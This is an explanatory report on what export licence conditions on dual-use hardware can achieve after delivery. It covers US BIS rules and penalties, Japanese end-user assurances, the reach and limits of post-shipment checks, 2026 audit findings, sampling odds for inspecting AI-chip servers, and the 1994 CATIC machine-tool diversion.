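# What a hardware licence condition can guarantee once chips leave the seller

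## What is a licence condition, and whom does it bind?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular party in another country. Governments often attach conditions to a licence, which limit where the item may be, who may use it or what they may use it for, or require someone to send reports. For instance, a government might let a foreign university buy a powerful computer provided that no military institute uses it.

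Many of these licences cover dual-use items, which are products or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, computers, thermal cameras and some chemicals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports and enforces the rules on them, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### From application to licence

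*Export Controls* (2004), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, gives the example of an American company that sells thermal imaging cameras to a company in India. The American exporter applies for the licence, and its application names the importer, the end user (the party that will finally use the cameras) and the end use (what that party wants them for). The importer and the end user may be the same firm, but often they are not, because the importer may sell the cameras on to other Indian companies.

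Diversion is when a camera ends up in a place, with a user or in a use that the licence did not approve. Sending it from India to a third country is a re-export, which needs its own US approval if US rules require a licence for that item in that country. Under the EAR, giving it to a different user inside India, or putting it to a different use there, is an in-country transfer.

*Part 750* of the EAR sets the timetable for BIS's licence decisions. BIS looks at the item, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, it either settles the matter itself or refers it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those agencies then have thirty days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and an agency that gives no reasoned answer in time counts as having no objection.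 Disputes go up through a series of interagency bodies and can reach the president. The whole process must finish within ninety days, not counting time spent on certain steps, including a pre-licence check on the foreign buyer, a request to the buyer's government for assurances about use, and negotiation with the applicant over the conditions.

That bargaining explains why conditions are so common. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 dual-use licences for "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia, and GAO found conditions on 99 percent of them. A senior Commerce official had said in a speech that conditions ease worries that might otherwise lead an agency to oppose the export. Officials therefore rely on conditions most heavily in the more worrying sales.

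### What conditions restrict

A licence restricts an item beyond its listed conditions. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), every licence since December 2014 has carried a sentence confining it to the items, end uses and parties described in the application. BIS then stopped routinely adding conditions such as "Civil end use only", reasoning that a buyer who never asked for a military use has no permission for one anyway. A recent licence with few listed conditions is therefore not necessarily a loose one. BIS also distinguishes conditions, which it is an offence to break, from riders, which are explanatory text that only puts the exporter on notice of rules that already apply.

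When GAO did its audit, the Commerce Department had 54 standard licence conditions and wrote others for individual cases. The conditions fall into six groups by what they restrict. The examples below come from GAO and from BIS's rules and FAQs.

| What the condition restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Quantity or performance | A number of units and a total dollar value; for chip-making equipment, the feature size of the circuits the buyer may produce with it |
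| Place | Delivery to a named site; no connection to a wide-area network without US permission |
| User | No military end users; no access for nationals of embargoed countries |
| Purpose | Civil use only; a chemical only for making pharmaceuticals |
| Resale | No resale or transfer without prior US approval |
| Reporting | Shipping documents from the exporter; reports from the party that receives the goods |

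A limit on the number of units is the easiest to enforce, because officials can compare the shipment with the licence before it leaves. The limits on place, user, purpose and resale matter only once the item is abroad, and the buyer can break them years later.

US rules do not by default tie an item to one location within a country. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the EAR cover, defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user", so a company that moves a machine to another city and keeps using it for the same work has not made one. Under Part 750, the recipient can also change its address within the same country without notifying BIS. If officials want the item to stay in one building, they have to write that into the licence.

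US licence conditions can also lapse. Once BIS relaxes its controls enough that the item could go to the same buyer without a licence, the old conditions no longer bind the exporter or the buyer. Both remain liable for earlier breaches.

### Whom the law can reach

Until delivery, a government can enforce a licence physically. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage, and it can order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded at a port of call. It can also revoke a licence at any time without notice. But revocation does not bring back a machine already installed in a factory, and from then on the government can enforce its rules only through people.

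The exporter is the easiest party to reach, because it is usually a company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country that issued the licence. Under Part 750, the exporter is responsible for all the terms of the licence except those directed at someone else. It must also send the conditions in writing to the parties they concern and, where the licence requires it, get a signed acknowledgement.

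BIS did not require written notice of licence conditions until November 2004 (BIS 2004). Before then, GAO's auditors visited 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia and found that only five had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to obey. In India, companies often thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale, and one produced its sales contract when the auditors asked for the licence conditions.

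Foreign buyers are harder to reach, although US law claims authority over them too. Part 734 covers "All U.S. origin items wherever located", as well as some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or come from American technology. The central provision on conditions is General Prohibition Nine, in BIS's *Part 736*: "You may not violate terms or conditions of a license". BIS's *Part 764*, which lists the offences, prohibits any "person" of any nationality from buying, storing, using or selling an item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it.

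Those words are harder to enforce abroad. Part 734 requires BIS officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. GAO noted that Commerce's special agents can make arrests and seize goods in the United States but may not conduct investigations while checking on exports overseas. If a foreign company ignores a US order and owns nothing in the United States, officials can seize little.

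BIS's *Partial Remand and Final Denial Order* (2020) concerns Nordic Maritime, a Singapore company that surveyed the seabed for oil and gas. In 2012 Nordic leased a ship carrying American survey equipment. Another firm, Reflect Geophysical, owned the equipment and held the US licence for it, which barred any transfer, resale or re-export without US approval. On 11 April Reflect's lawyers learned that the ship was heading for Iranian waters and warned Nordic's chairman that using the equipment there would breach the licence. Nordic began surveying an Iranian gas field around 1 May. By the end of June it had a copy of the licence, including its conditions, but it kept surveying until about April 2013.

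In 2017 BIS brought charges of re-exporting to Iran without a licence, acting with knowledge of a violation, and misleading investigators. Its evidence that Nordic knew included the warning letter and the copy of the licence. Nordic and its chairman told the judge that they would not take part in the trial. The judge recommended a fine of $31.4 million, twice the value of the survey contract. In March 2020, almost seven years after the survey ended, BIS upheld the findings, barred Nordic and its chairman from US exports for fifteen years, and sent the fine back to be recalculated.

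Foreign companies with more business at stake behave differently. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of enforcement, describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch in June 2026. Bosch had made sensors and software in Germany for the Chinese company Huawei, but its plants relied on equipment derived from American technology, so the sales needed US licences. Bosch had reported itself. The case involved missing licences rather than broken conditions, but it suggests that the reach of US law over a foreign firm depends a good deal on how much the firm needs American goods, customers or goodwill.

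### Penalties

The heaviest penalties fall on people a US court can summon. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls allows up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil fines for lesser fault without a criminal trial. Its *Penalties* page lists the maximum, as of January 2025, as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A court that convicts an exporter also orders forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds, and BIS can then bar the exporter from the export trade for up to ten years. A licence obtained with false statements is void from the day of issue, so every shipment under it was illegal.

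BIS uses these powers. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, which Miller & Chevalier report was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. That case too concerned exports without a licence, so it shows how much an exporter can lose but is little evidence of how often anyone is penalised for breaking a condition.

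Foreign buyers face the same penalties in law, but in practice BIS mostly relies on cutting off their supply. It can refuse future licences or issue a denial order, which bars the named party from any trade under the EAR and bars everyone else from such trade with that party. A temporary denial order, which BIS can issue without hearing the other side, lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, a public list of parties that suppliers generally need a licence to sell to. By Miller & Chevalier's figures, BIS added 143 names to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

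All of these measures work by blocking future purchases. They strongly affect a buyer who will need more equipment, spare parts or repairs, but barely affect one who wanted a single machine and now has it. They also depend on the buyer keeping its identity. A front company set up for one purchase can close after delivery, and a ban on its name then has little effect on its owners.

### Japan's written assurances

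Japan relies more on the seller's relationship with the buyer. Its trade ministry, METI, requires the exporter of a controlled machine tool to obtain a signed promise from the end user. *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a guide for dealers abroad from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), reproduces a sample. The end user promises to use the machine and any replicas "for civil use only", never to make weapons of mass destruction or missiles with them, and not to resell, move or export them without the exporter's prior written consent. METI may add other commitments, such as a ban on making components for military goods.

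Three such documents restrict the buyer to different degrees. According to a companion guide by JMTBA (2024), a Statement of Assurance commits the user only to consult the exporter before exporting the machine. A Letter of Assurance extends that duty to reselling the machine and to relocating it, which US rules leave to special conditions. An End-Use Certificate lets the user resell, but the user must explain the commitments to the purchaser and obtain a certificate from them. The promises last until the user wears the machine out or scraps it.

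Dealers and exporters do much of the monitoring. JMTBA asks dealers who visit a customer on other business to check whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, whether the same firm owns and uses it, and whether another company in the building does military work. It also wants to hear about bankruptcies, mergers and evacuations after disasters, when a machine may change hands without anyone meaning to break a promise. If the user breaks its promise, METI may ask the exporter to stop doing business with the local dealer. Like the American blacklist, this penalty hurts only those who want to keep trading, but it also gives the dealer its own reason to monitor the customer.

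### Three meanings of "guarantee"

When officials say that a condition guarantees something, they may mean any of three things. The strongest is prevention, where the buyer cannot break the condition because the item will not work in the wrong place or the wrong hands. For example, a machine tool may be designed to shut down when someone moves it. Detection is weaker, because the buyer can break the condition but the government will find out through an inspection visit, a report or a tip. Punishment is the weakest, and means only that the buyer or the exporter will face a penalty after a breach.

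A written condition on its own can lead to punishment at most, and only if someone detects the breach. Detecting a planned breach may not prevent it either. In the Nordic case, the licence holder knew where the ship was going almost three weeks before the survey began, but could only send a warning letter. Sometimes a check comes in time to matter. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$25000 penalty for export violations* (2024), a law firm's note, describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that had promised to use an American product to make seal rings for sale at home and not to re-export them. During an inspection visit, its director said the company had intended to send the rings to Azerbaijan. The penalty was $25,000, and BIS suspended half of it.

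Whether punishment deters anyone depends on the odds of detection. Suppose the fine is the civil maximum of twice the value of the sale, and the chance of discovery is 5 percent. The expected fine is then a tenth of the sale's value, so a reseller who makes more than that on the diversion still profits on average. Prison and the loss of all future trade add considerably to the deterrent for an established exporter. A buyer abroad whom no US court can summon may never have to pay even the fine, so deterrence depends mainly on whether that buyer will need anything from the seller again.

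## What does a post-shipment check find out?

Penalties deter a buyer only if someone is likely to notice the breach. BIS detects breaches mainly through post-shipment checks, in which an American official visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the item is there and being used as stated. BIS also visits some buyers before deciding on a licence, to find out whether they are genuine. It calls both kinds of visit end-use checks, and some of its counts combine them.

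### How BIS carries out a check

BIS first decides whom to visit. Analysts called export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, including goods that needed no licence. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, which the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published in May 2026, describes how eight specialists did this for checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most did not say whether they used BIS's own priorities document, and one was unfamiliar with it. One specialist looked at shipments from the past year, while another went back five years. They sifted through millions of records, mostly by hand.

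About a quarter of BIS checks end in something other than a favourable rating, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That share is not an estimate of how many buyers cheat, because the specialists look for trouble and the buyers they pick are not typical.

Next, the specialist asks the exporter for paperwork, ideally including the licence with its conditions, the invoice and a technical description of the item. BIS does not require these papers, so an officer may arrive without them. The specialist also notifies the buyer, the buyer's government or both, and the officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The buyer therefore usually knows an inspector is coming.

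The host government's control over checks varies by country. In 2003, when GAO did its fieldwork, Hong Kong let American officials check whatever they wanted without telling the authorities. Russia did not require notice either, though government bodies sometimes wanted to approve a visit in advance. India had refused access to some sites but became more open to checks in May. China set the procedure for every visit and limited the number of checks each year.

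According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, BIS had only 11 export control officers, in nine countries, to do these checks in 2024. Elsewhere it sends pairs of agents from the United States, who usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. These trips have no dedicated budget, and a country outside the officers' regions gets one only every two or three years. Four American chipmakers' exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, when Russia was obtaining chips through third countries. BIS made five checks in Armenia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and none in neighbouring Georgia.

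At the site, the officer must establish whether the goods are there, whether the buyer can account for the whole shipment, and whether the buyer is using the goods as the licence states. The officer also notes signs of impropriety and evasive answers. American officials cannot conduct investigations during these visits, so the officer depends on what the buyer agrees to show. Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

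| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a breach, such as a different user, place or use | Put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for instance because nobody was at the address or the buyer could not show the item | Put the buyer on the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

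The watch list flags the buyer's future licence applications for closer review. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that may become a case. After an unfavourable rating, BIS also sends agents to the American exporter to find out what it knew.

BIS puts foreign companies on its Unverified List when it has been unable to vouch for them but has too little evidence to blacklist them. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), exporters dealing with a listed company cannot use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without an individual licence. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a written statement from the company. A listed company can still buy American goods, but with more paperwork.

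BIS used different ratings in the early 2000s, so results are a little hard to compare over time. A joint review by the inspectors general of six departments and agencies (Interagency Offices of Inspector General, 2007) lists four ratings: favourable, unfavourable, limited and not conclusive. A company that refused to meet the officer was rated unfavourable then, but a company that does not cooperate today is normally rated unverified.

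### What a favourable rating is worth

GAO's 2004 audit covered 7,680 licences from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Nearly all carried conditions, but the Commerce Department had made post-shipment checks on only 428, or about 6 percent. Commerce officials rated 82 percent of those checks favourable. GAO's staff read the reports on all 428, watched a team carry out a check in Russia, and interviewed companies that had already had a visit.

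Officials gave a favourable rating 62 times without seeing the item, more than one in six of all favourable ratings. Sometimes the item was somewhere else, and sometimes the buyer had used it up or built it into another product. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field. The agents talked to the company's officials and rated the check favourable.

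In 104 of the 428 checks, officials visited the importer's office and never went to the company using the item. They still rated 57 of these checks favourable. One Indian firm had sold thermal cameras on to other Indian companies, and the inspectors had only the firm's word that its customers were obeying the conditions.

Checking the conditions was harder still. Nine of the 25 companies GAO interviewed said American officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. When officials did raise them, they often asked only whether the company was complying. Most of the 25 had no copy of the conditions.

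Most of the inspectors also lacked the training to judge the answers. GAO surveyed the 35 agents who had made these visits, and 26 replied. More than three quarters of those who replied had received no training in fields such as electronics, telecommunications, information security, and sensors and lasers, yet those fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern. About two thirds found it easy to assess conditions on computers and machine tools, but about three quarters did not find it easy for toxic chemicals, software or biological pathogens.

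Technical expertise can fix some of this. In February 2003, Commerce and Defense Department engineers spent a day learning about a set of chip-making tools and how to tell whether a factory was using them within the licence's terms. They then inspected the tools in China and concluded that the company had complied. GAO cited this preparation as an example of what other checks lacked, and Commerce wrote new guidelines for a day of technical training before agents travel.

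A competent visit can establish whether an item is at its licensed site on a given day. Conditions on use are harder to check, because the inspector has to understand the equipment and the buyer has to let them examine it closely. A visit cannot confirm that the buyer will keep to a condition on future conduct, such as a ban on resale.

Commerce objected that GAO had overestimated the role of checks in ensuring compliance. GAO pointed to the department's own guidance, which called them the first line of defence after export. But the results had few consequences. Worldwide, 81 unfavourable checks over the three years put 53 companies on the secret watch list, and those companies could still get licences. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check, although their database did not record where cases came from.

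### The audits of 2026

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, published in June 2026, looked at post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
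| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 |

This works out at about one check for every 14,600 exports, or 0.007 percent. The figure is not comparable with GAO's 6 percent, so the difference does not show that checking has collapsed. GAO counted licences, while the inspector general counted every export, including the great majority that need no licence and that BIS has no reason to inspect. BIS raised this objection in its reply to the May audit, giving farm products as an example.

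A rough modern counterpart to GAO's figure is at most about 4 percent of licences. BIS opened 2,988 end-use checks of all kinds worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, and it was handling more than 40,000 licences a year by 2023. The 4 percent assumes that every check was a post-shipment visit to a licensed buyer. The true share must be lower, since some checks come before the licence and others concern unlicensed goods.

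BIS also lost track of some checks that it had already approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 of the 642 still open in the case system. Of those, 23 checks, on goods worth about $1.75 million, had never taken place. The other 76 had mostly taken place, but nobody had rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, which BIS's guidance requires within five or ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delay, staff had not opened investigative leads on five checks or added the companies from 13 others to the watch list. The system could not send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of it.

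The audit on Russia and Belarus found similar lapses. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks related to the two countries, mostly on goods that might be forwarded there. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable because they found signs of a breach, and 94 unverified because they could not establish what had happened. BIS argued that the checks had proved their worth, since almost 20 percent were unfavourable or unverified. That is partly right, as the specialists were evidently picking some of the right targets, but most of those checks were unverified and did not find a breach.

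Follow-up was inconsistent. Of the 38 unfavourable checks, seven produced no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a watch-list entry and another 23 took more than a year to lead to one. In fiscal 2022, BIS put no company from an unverified check on the public Unverified List. In one case, a buyer supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request for a visit. The officer recommended listing the buyer, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. By the time of the audit, BIS had opened 290 cases concerning exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. A case generally takes four to five years.

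The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. BIS refused, saying that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The auditors answered that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. Both sides have a point. More hasty visits would produce more of the favourable ratings that GAO criticised, but without an estimate of how many checks are needed, nobody can say whether the present number is close to enough.

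### Access in China

American officials have no right to enter a Chinese factory without China's consent. Until 2004, China's refusals prevented many checks. On 12 April that year, the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce signed the End Use Visit Understanding, which let BIS check a wider range of licensed goods. The Interagency Offices of Inspector General judged several of its terms restrictive and many of the checks late, but put the details in a classified appendix. When auditors accompanied BIS's Beijing officer on a visit to a company in Guangzhou, officials from the Chinese ministry came too.

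Hong Kong gave BIS much freer access, but the same review criticised BIS for making too little use of it. Many goods that needed a licence for mainland China could go to Hong Kong without one, so Hong Kong was an obvious place to buy them and forward them to the mainland. BIS stationed an officer there in 2004 but requested few post-shipment checks the following year, and wasted some on goods that anyone could legally send on to the mainland.

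Before October 2022, a Chinese refusal to allow a check had relatively minor consequences for the buyer. BIS could put the company on the Unverified List, where it might stay for years. A BIS rule of August 2008 had already made blocking a check grounds for adding a company to the Entity List, but it described conduct such as refusing access or giving false information. The rule did not clearly apply when the company was willing but its government never scheduled the visit.

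On 7 October 2022, BIS changed the rule so that a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government can itself be grounds for putting a company on the Entity List, even when the company has no control over it. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* summarises the two deadlines in an accompanying memorandum. If a government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After 60 more days without a check, the company goes to the Entity List unless a committee of several agencies decides against it, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) noted. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

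BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day, among them Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large maker of memory chips, and several universities. It removed nine others whose checks it had been able to complete. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day clock started at once, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so they had until about 6 December.

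The deadline passed in Russia without checks. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), dated 16 December, moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List, and LexBlog reported that these were the first listings under the new rule. China seems to have responded differently. BIS verified 27 parties and took them off the Unverified List soon after the policy began. It also moved one Chinese company from that list to the Entity List in December, but gave other grounds.

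The number of checks also rose, from 62 in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the policy. The threat to blacklist companies probably explains part of the increase, since it gave the Chinese government a reason to schedule visits and Chinese companies a reason to lobby for them. It is hard to say how large a part, because China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter and BIS was checking many more buyers worldwide for diversion to Russia. Some Chinese companies are still added to the list. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025) added 18 parties that April, five of them in China and six in Finland.

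The policy made the consequences of refusing a visit more serious. It did less to improve the quality of visits, because a host government can meet the deadline by allowing a short tour with its own officials present. It also gives little reason to cooperate to a company that is already on the Entity List or expects to be.

BIS has also had trouble staffing the visits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a House committee's review in which a former official recalled only one bureau employee who was proficient in Mandarin.

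### Whether other exporters send inspectors

Visits of this kind seem to be largely an American practice, though the evidence is old and narrow. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) examined exports of cruise missiles, drones and related technology, and found that other supplier countries attached conditions to these sales but few reported monitoring the goods after export. Much has changed since then, and a government may monitor buyers without disclosing it. Japan, as described earlier, gets much of its information from dealers who visit customers anyway.

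The United States also made few checks on exported missile technology. The Commerce Department visited buyers for about 1 percent of the 2,490 missile-related licences issued in fiscal years 1998 to 2002. The State Department, which licenses military goods, made visits for four of 786 licences and reported problems with three. The Defense Department checked none of the more than 500 cruise missiles it had transferred to other governments. When the United States has wanted closer supervision, it has made separate arrangements, such as visits to exported computers in the 1990s and monitors at foreign satellite launch sites.

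### How many servers an inspector would need to see

Visits are expensive, so it matters how much an inspector can learn from seeing part of a shipment. Suppose a company buys 10,000 AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models, and installs them in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. It sells 125 of the servers, a tenth of the total, to someone the licence does not allow. An inspector picks 30 servers at random from the company's inventory and asks to see them.

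The inspector misses the loss only if all 30 happen to be among the 1,125 that remain. The chance that the first is there is 1,125 in 1,250, or 90 percent. If it is, the chance that the second is also there is 1,124 in 1,249, and so on. Multiplying all 30 gives

1,125/1,250 × 1,124/1,249 × … × 1,096/1,221 ≈ 0.04

so the inspector finds at least one server missing about 96 percent of the time. The size of the site hardly affects this. If a tenth of the servers were missing from a site ten times as large, 30 random picks would still reveal it about 96 percent of the time.

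The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of servers missing. If the company has sold only 12 servers, or 96 chips, the same 30 picks reveal a loss about 25 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, the inspector would have to check about 275 servers, more than a fifth of the site. A modest sample can catch a company that resells a large part of its purchase, but it will probably miss one that resells a few servers at a time.

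The chance of detection also depends on how the chips were removed. If the company had pulled those 96 chips from 96 different servers, a random sample of 30 servers would include at least one incomplete server about 91 percent of the time. But the inspector would have to open each sampled server and count its chips, because counting the servers in the racks would not reveal the loss. The inspector would also need a list of serial numbers from the exporter, because a company could fill the gaps with other hardware. Even then the result may be unclear. According to GAO, when a serial number did not match the manufacturer's, officials treated the check as inconclusive, not as evidence of diversion.

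These figures assume that the inspector chooses which servers to see. If the company chooses the 30 servers, it will show 30 of the 1,125 it still has, and the chance of discovery falls to zero. It can get the same result less openly by keeping one hall off limits for security reasons and listing the missing servers as inside it. With enough notice, it could also borrow the servers back for the day. Rules on who picks the sample and how much warning the company gets matter more than whether the inspector sees 30 servers or 60.

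The 96 percent also applies only to a site that BIS visits. If BIS checked a random 6 percent of licences, the share GAO found in 2004, the overall chance of catching the company would be just under 6 percent. BIS would presumably be more likely to check a sale of 10,000 AI chips. But even a thorough visit covers only a single day. A company that moves its servers the next morning still has a favourable rating on file, and if it is in a country outside the officers' regions, BIS may not return for two or three years.

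## Can a machine tool be kept where it was licensed to go?

Machine tools cut, bend and measure metal parts, and a factory can use the same ones to build airliners or fighters. They ought to be easier to track than most dual-use goods because they are heavy, need a suitable floor and power supply, and stay in use for decades. The United States relied on conditions about where and how they could be used when it allowed nineteen to be exported to China in 1994.

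### The sale to CATIC

In 1992 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas agreed to the Trunkliner programme, a project to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that did much of the buying for China's military and civil aviation. McDonnell Douglas was also closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile, and CATIC bought much of its equipment. According to a 1996 GAO report, 19 of the machines needed individual licences. Ten of those were five-axis machines, which cut metal in five directions at once and can make the light, strong parts that aircraft need.

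McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences in May 1994 and named the user as the CATIC Machining Center in Beijing. The centre did not exist yet, so the Commerce Department skipped its pre-licence check. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the machines had more capacity than was needed to build 40 airliners. In July the press reported that China would build only 20. In August McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle with CATIC to change that contract.

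Commerce thought the risk of diversion was low. McDonnell Douglas would have staff at the centre for at least four years, the machines were between 9 and 26 years old, and China could buy similar ones elsewhere. Several Defense officials told GAO that attaching conditions was their best strategy, because they expected the senior committee to approve the sale anyway.

On 13 September the American embassy obtained CATIC's written promise about use. The embassy reported this in a cable, adding that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre. Defense officials said they never received the cable. Commerce issued the licences on 14 September.

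CATIC shipped the first machines on 12 November, eight days after the two companies formally halved the number of airliners to be built in China. By February 1995, it had shipped 15 of the 19. When McDonnell Douglas staff looked for them on 24 March, none were where the licences required. CATIC had left nine at two sites in the port city of Tianjin and sent six to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made motorcycles as well as fighters and cruise missiles for the Chinese military.

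McDonnell Douglas reported this on 4 April. Six weeks later Commerce suspended the licences for the four machines still in the United States and told the company to store the rest together in Tianjin. In August the company asked instead for permission to leave the six at Nanchang, where they would make parts for training aircraft and motorcycles. Its staff visited the factory that month and found that Nanchang had put up a building for one of the six, a stretch press that forms sheet metal over a mould, and had begun to install the press. Commerce refused to let the machines stay.

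Accounts differ on whether the press ever ran. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reproduces a late 1995 memo in which Commerce investigators wrote that CATIC had made the press operational. According to GAO's chronology, the building had no electricity in August 1995, and the press had no electrical or hydraulic connections the following February. GAO's account is more specific and probably right, but both accounts rest on what McDonnell Douglas staff saw, because China objected to American post-shipment checks and embassy officials did not go to Nanchang.

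Commerce's enforcement office opened a formal investigation only after the Defense Department asked for one in October, six months after the company's report. Its Los Angeles investigators wanted a temporary denial order to cut CATIC off from American exports. Headquarters turned them down, saying such orders were meant to prevent an imminent breach, not to punish a past one.

In January 1996, about a week before the US government approved the transfer, CATIC moved five of the six machines from Nanchang to the Shanghai factory that assembled the Trunkliners. The last pieces of the press arrived in August, more than sixteen months after the company discovered the diversion. The Shanghai factory already had two presses and told GAO it had no plans to use this one.

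### What the fourteen conditions achieved

The licences carried fourteen conditions, which GAO printed in full. The table gives each one in short form, with its effect by late 1996.

| | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load only cutting programs for the Trunkliner or other agreed McDonnell Douglas work | None yet, as no machine was running |
| 2 | Put passwords on the machines' controllers where possible | None yet |
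| 3 | Install the machines at the CATIC centre; until then, store them in one place and report where | CATIC broke it on delivery, but the duty to report led the company to look |
| 4 | Fit meters, log running hours daily and send in the logs each quarter | None yet |
| 5 | Company reports quarterly for two years after installation and may inspect the machines anywhere; a US official visits after installation | Company staff found the half-installed press; a US official saw crates in Shanghai in April 1996 |
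| 6 | No resale, transfer or re-export without US approval | CATIC broke it, which gave Commerce a ground for refusing to let the machines stay |
| 7 | Civil use only, for the Trunkliner and related work | Nanchang had no part in that work, but CATIC gave the machines up before using them |
| 8 | No military or nuclear users or uses | CATIC sent six machines to a military manufacturer; GAO found no misuse |
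| 9 | Transfer only the technical data needed for upkeep and operation | GAO reported no breach |
| 10 | Company tells the buyer all the conditions | It did, in speech and in writing |
| 11 | A senior CATIC official gives a written promise | CATIC gave it and broke it; a Commerce official thought it useful as leverage |
| 12 | Company visitors report unauthorised use at once | They telephoned Commerce about the press in August 1995 |
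| 13 | No export of controlled parts from these machines to Libya, Cuba or North Korea | None yet, as there were no parts |
| 14 | Company reports changes to the airliner contract; officials count spare capacity in later licensing decisions | Did not stop shipment after the contract shrank |

The passwords, meters and approved programs required by the licence mattered only once a machine was running, but CATIC diverted the machines while they were still in crates. Officials had also doubted that these controls would reveal much. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made. A McDonnell Douglas visitor might notice that a part did not belong to a Trunkliner, but could not necessarily tell whether it belonged to a missile or a motorcycle. The quarterly reports were to last only two years, even though other American factories were still using machines of a similar age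 and Chinese workshops could refurbish the diverted ones.

The useful conditions required the seller to inspect the machines and report its findings to the government. CATIC's reasons for returning the machines are less certain. A senior Commerce official credited the written promise, which gave Washington something to insist on. But CATIC had already broken that promise once, and it had other reasons to cooperate. It still wanted the four machines that were in the United States, it had other licence applications pending, and the Trunkliner programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion.

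### How the case ended

A federal grand jury indicted CATIC, three of its affiliates, McDonnell Douglas, its Douglas Aircraft subsidiary and three individuals in October 1999. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that McDonnell Douglas had hidden from officials that the airliner contract was in jeopardy. It also alleged that CATIC had sold some of the machines to Nanchang before McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences, which would mean the buyer had arranged to break the conditions before anyone wrote them.

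One defendant was Robert Hitt, who had run Douglas Aircraft's China office. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that prosecutors had charged him too late, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Export Case Ruling May Favor Boeing*. Prosecutors had five years from the end of the alleged conspiracy, and the court agreed with the trial judge that it had ended on 14 September 1994, when Commerce issued the licences. They had missed the deadline by five weeks. The enforcement office had waited six months in 1995 before it began to investigate.

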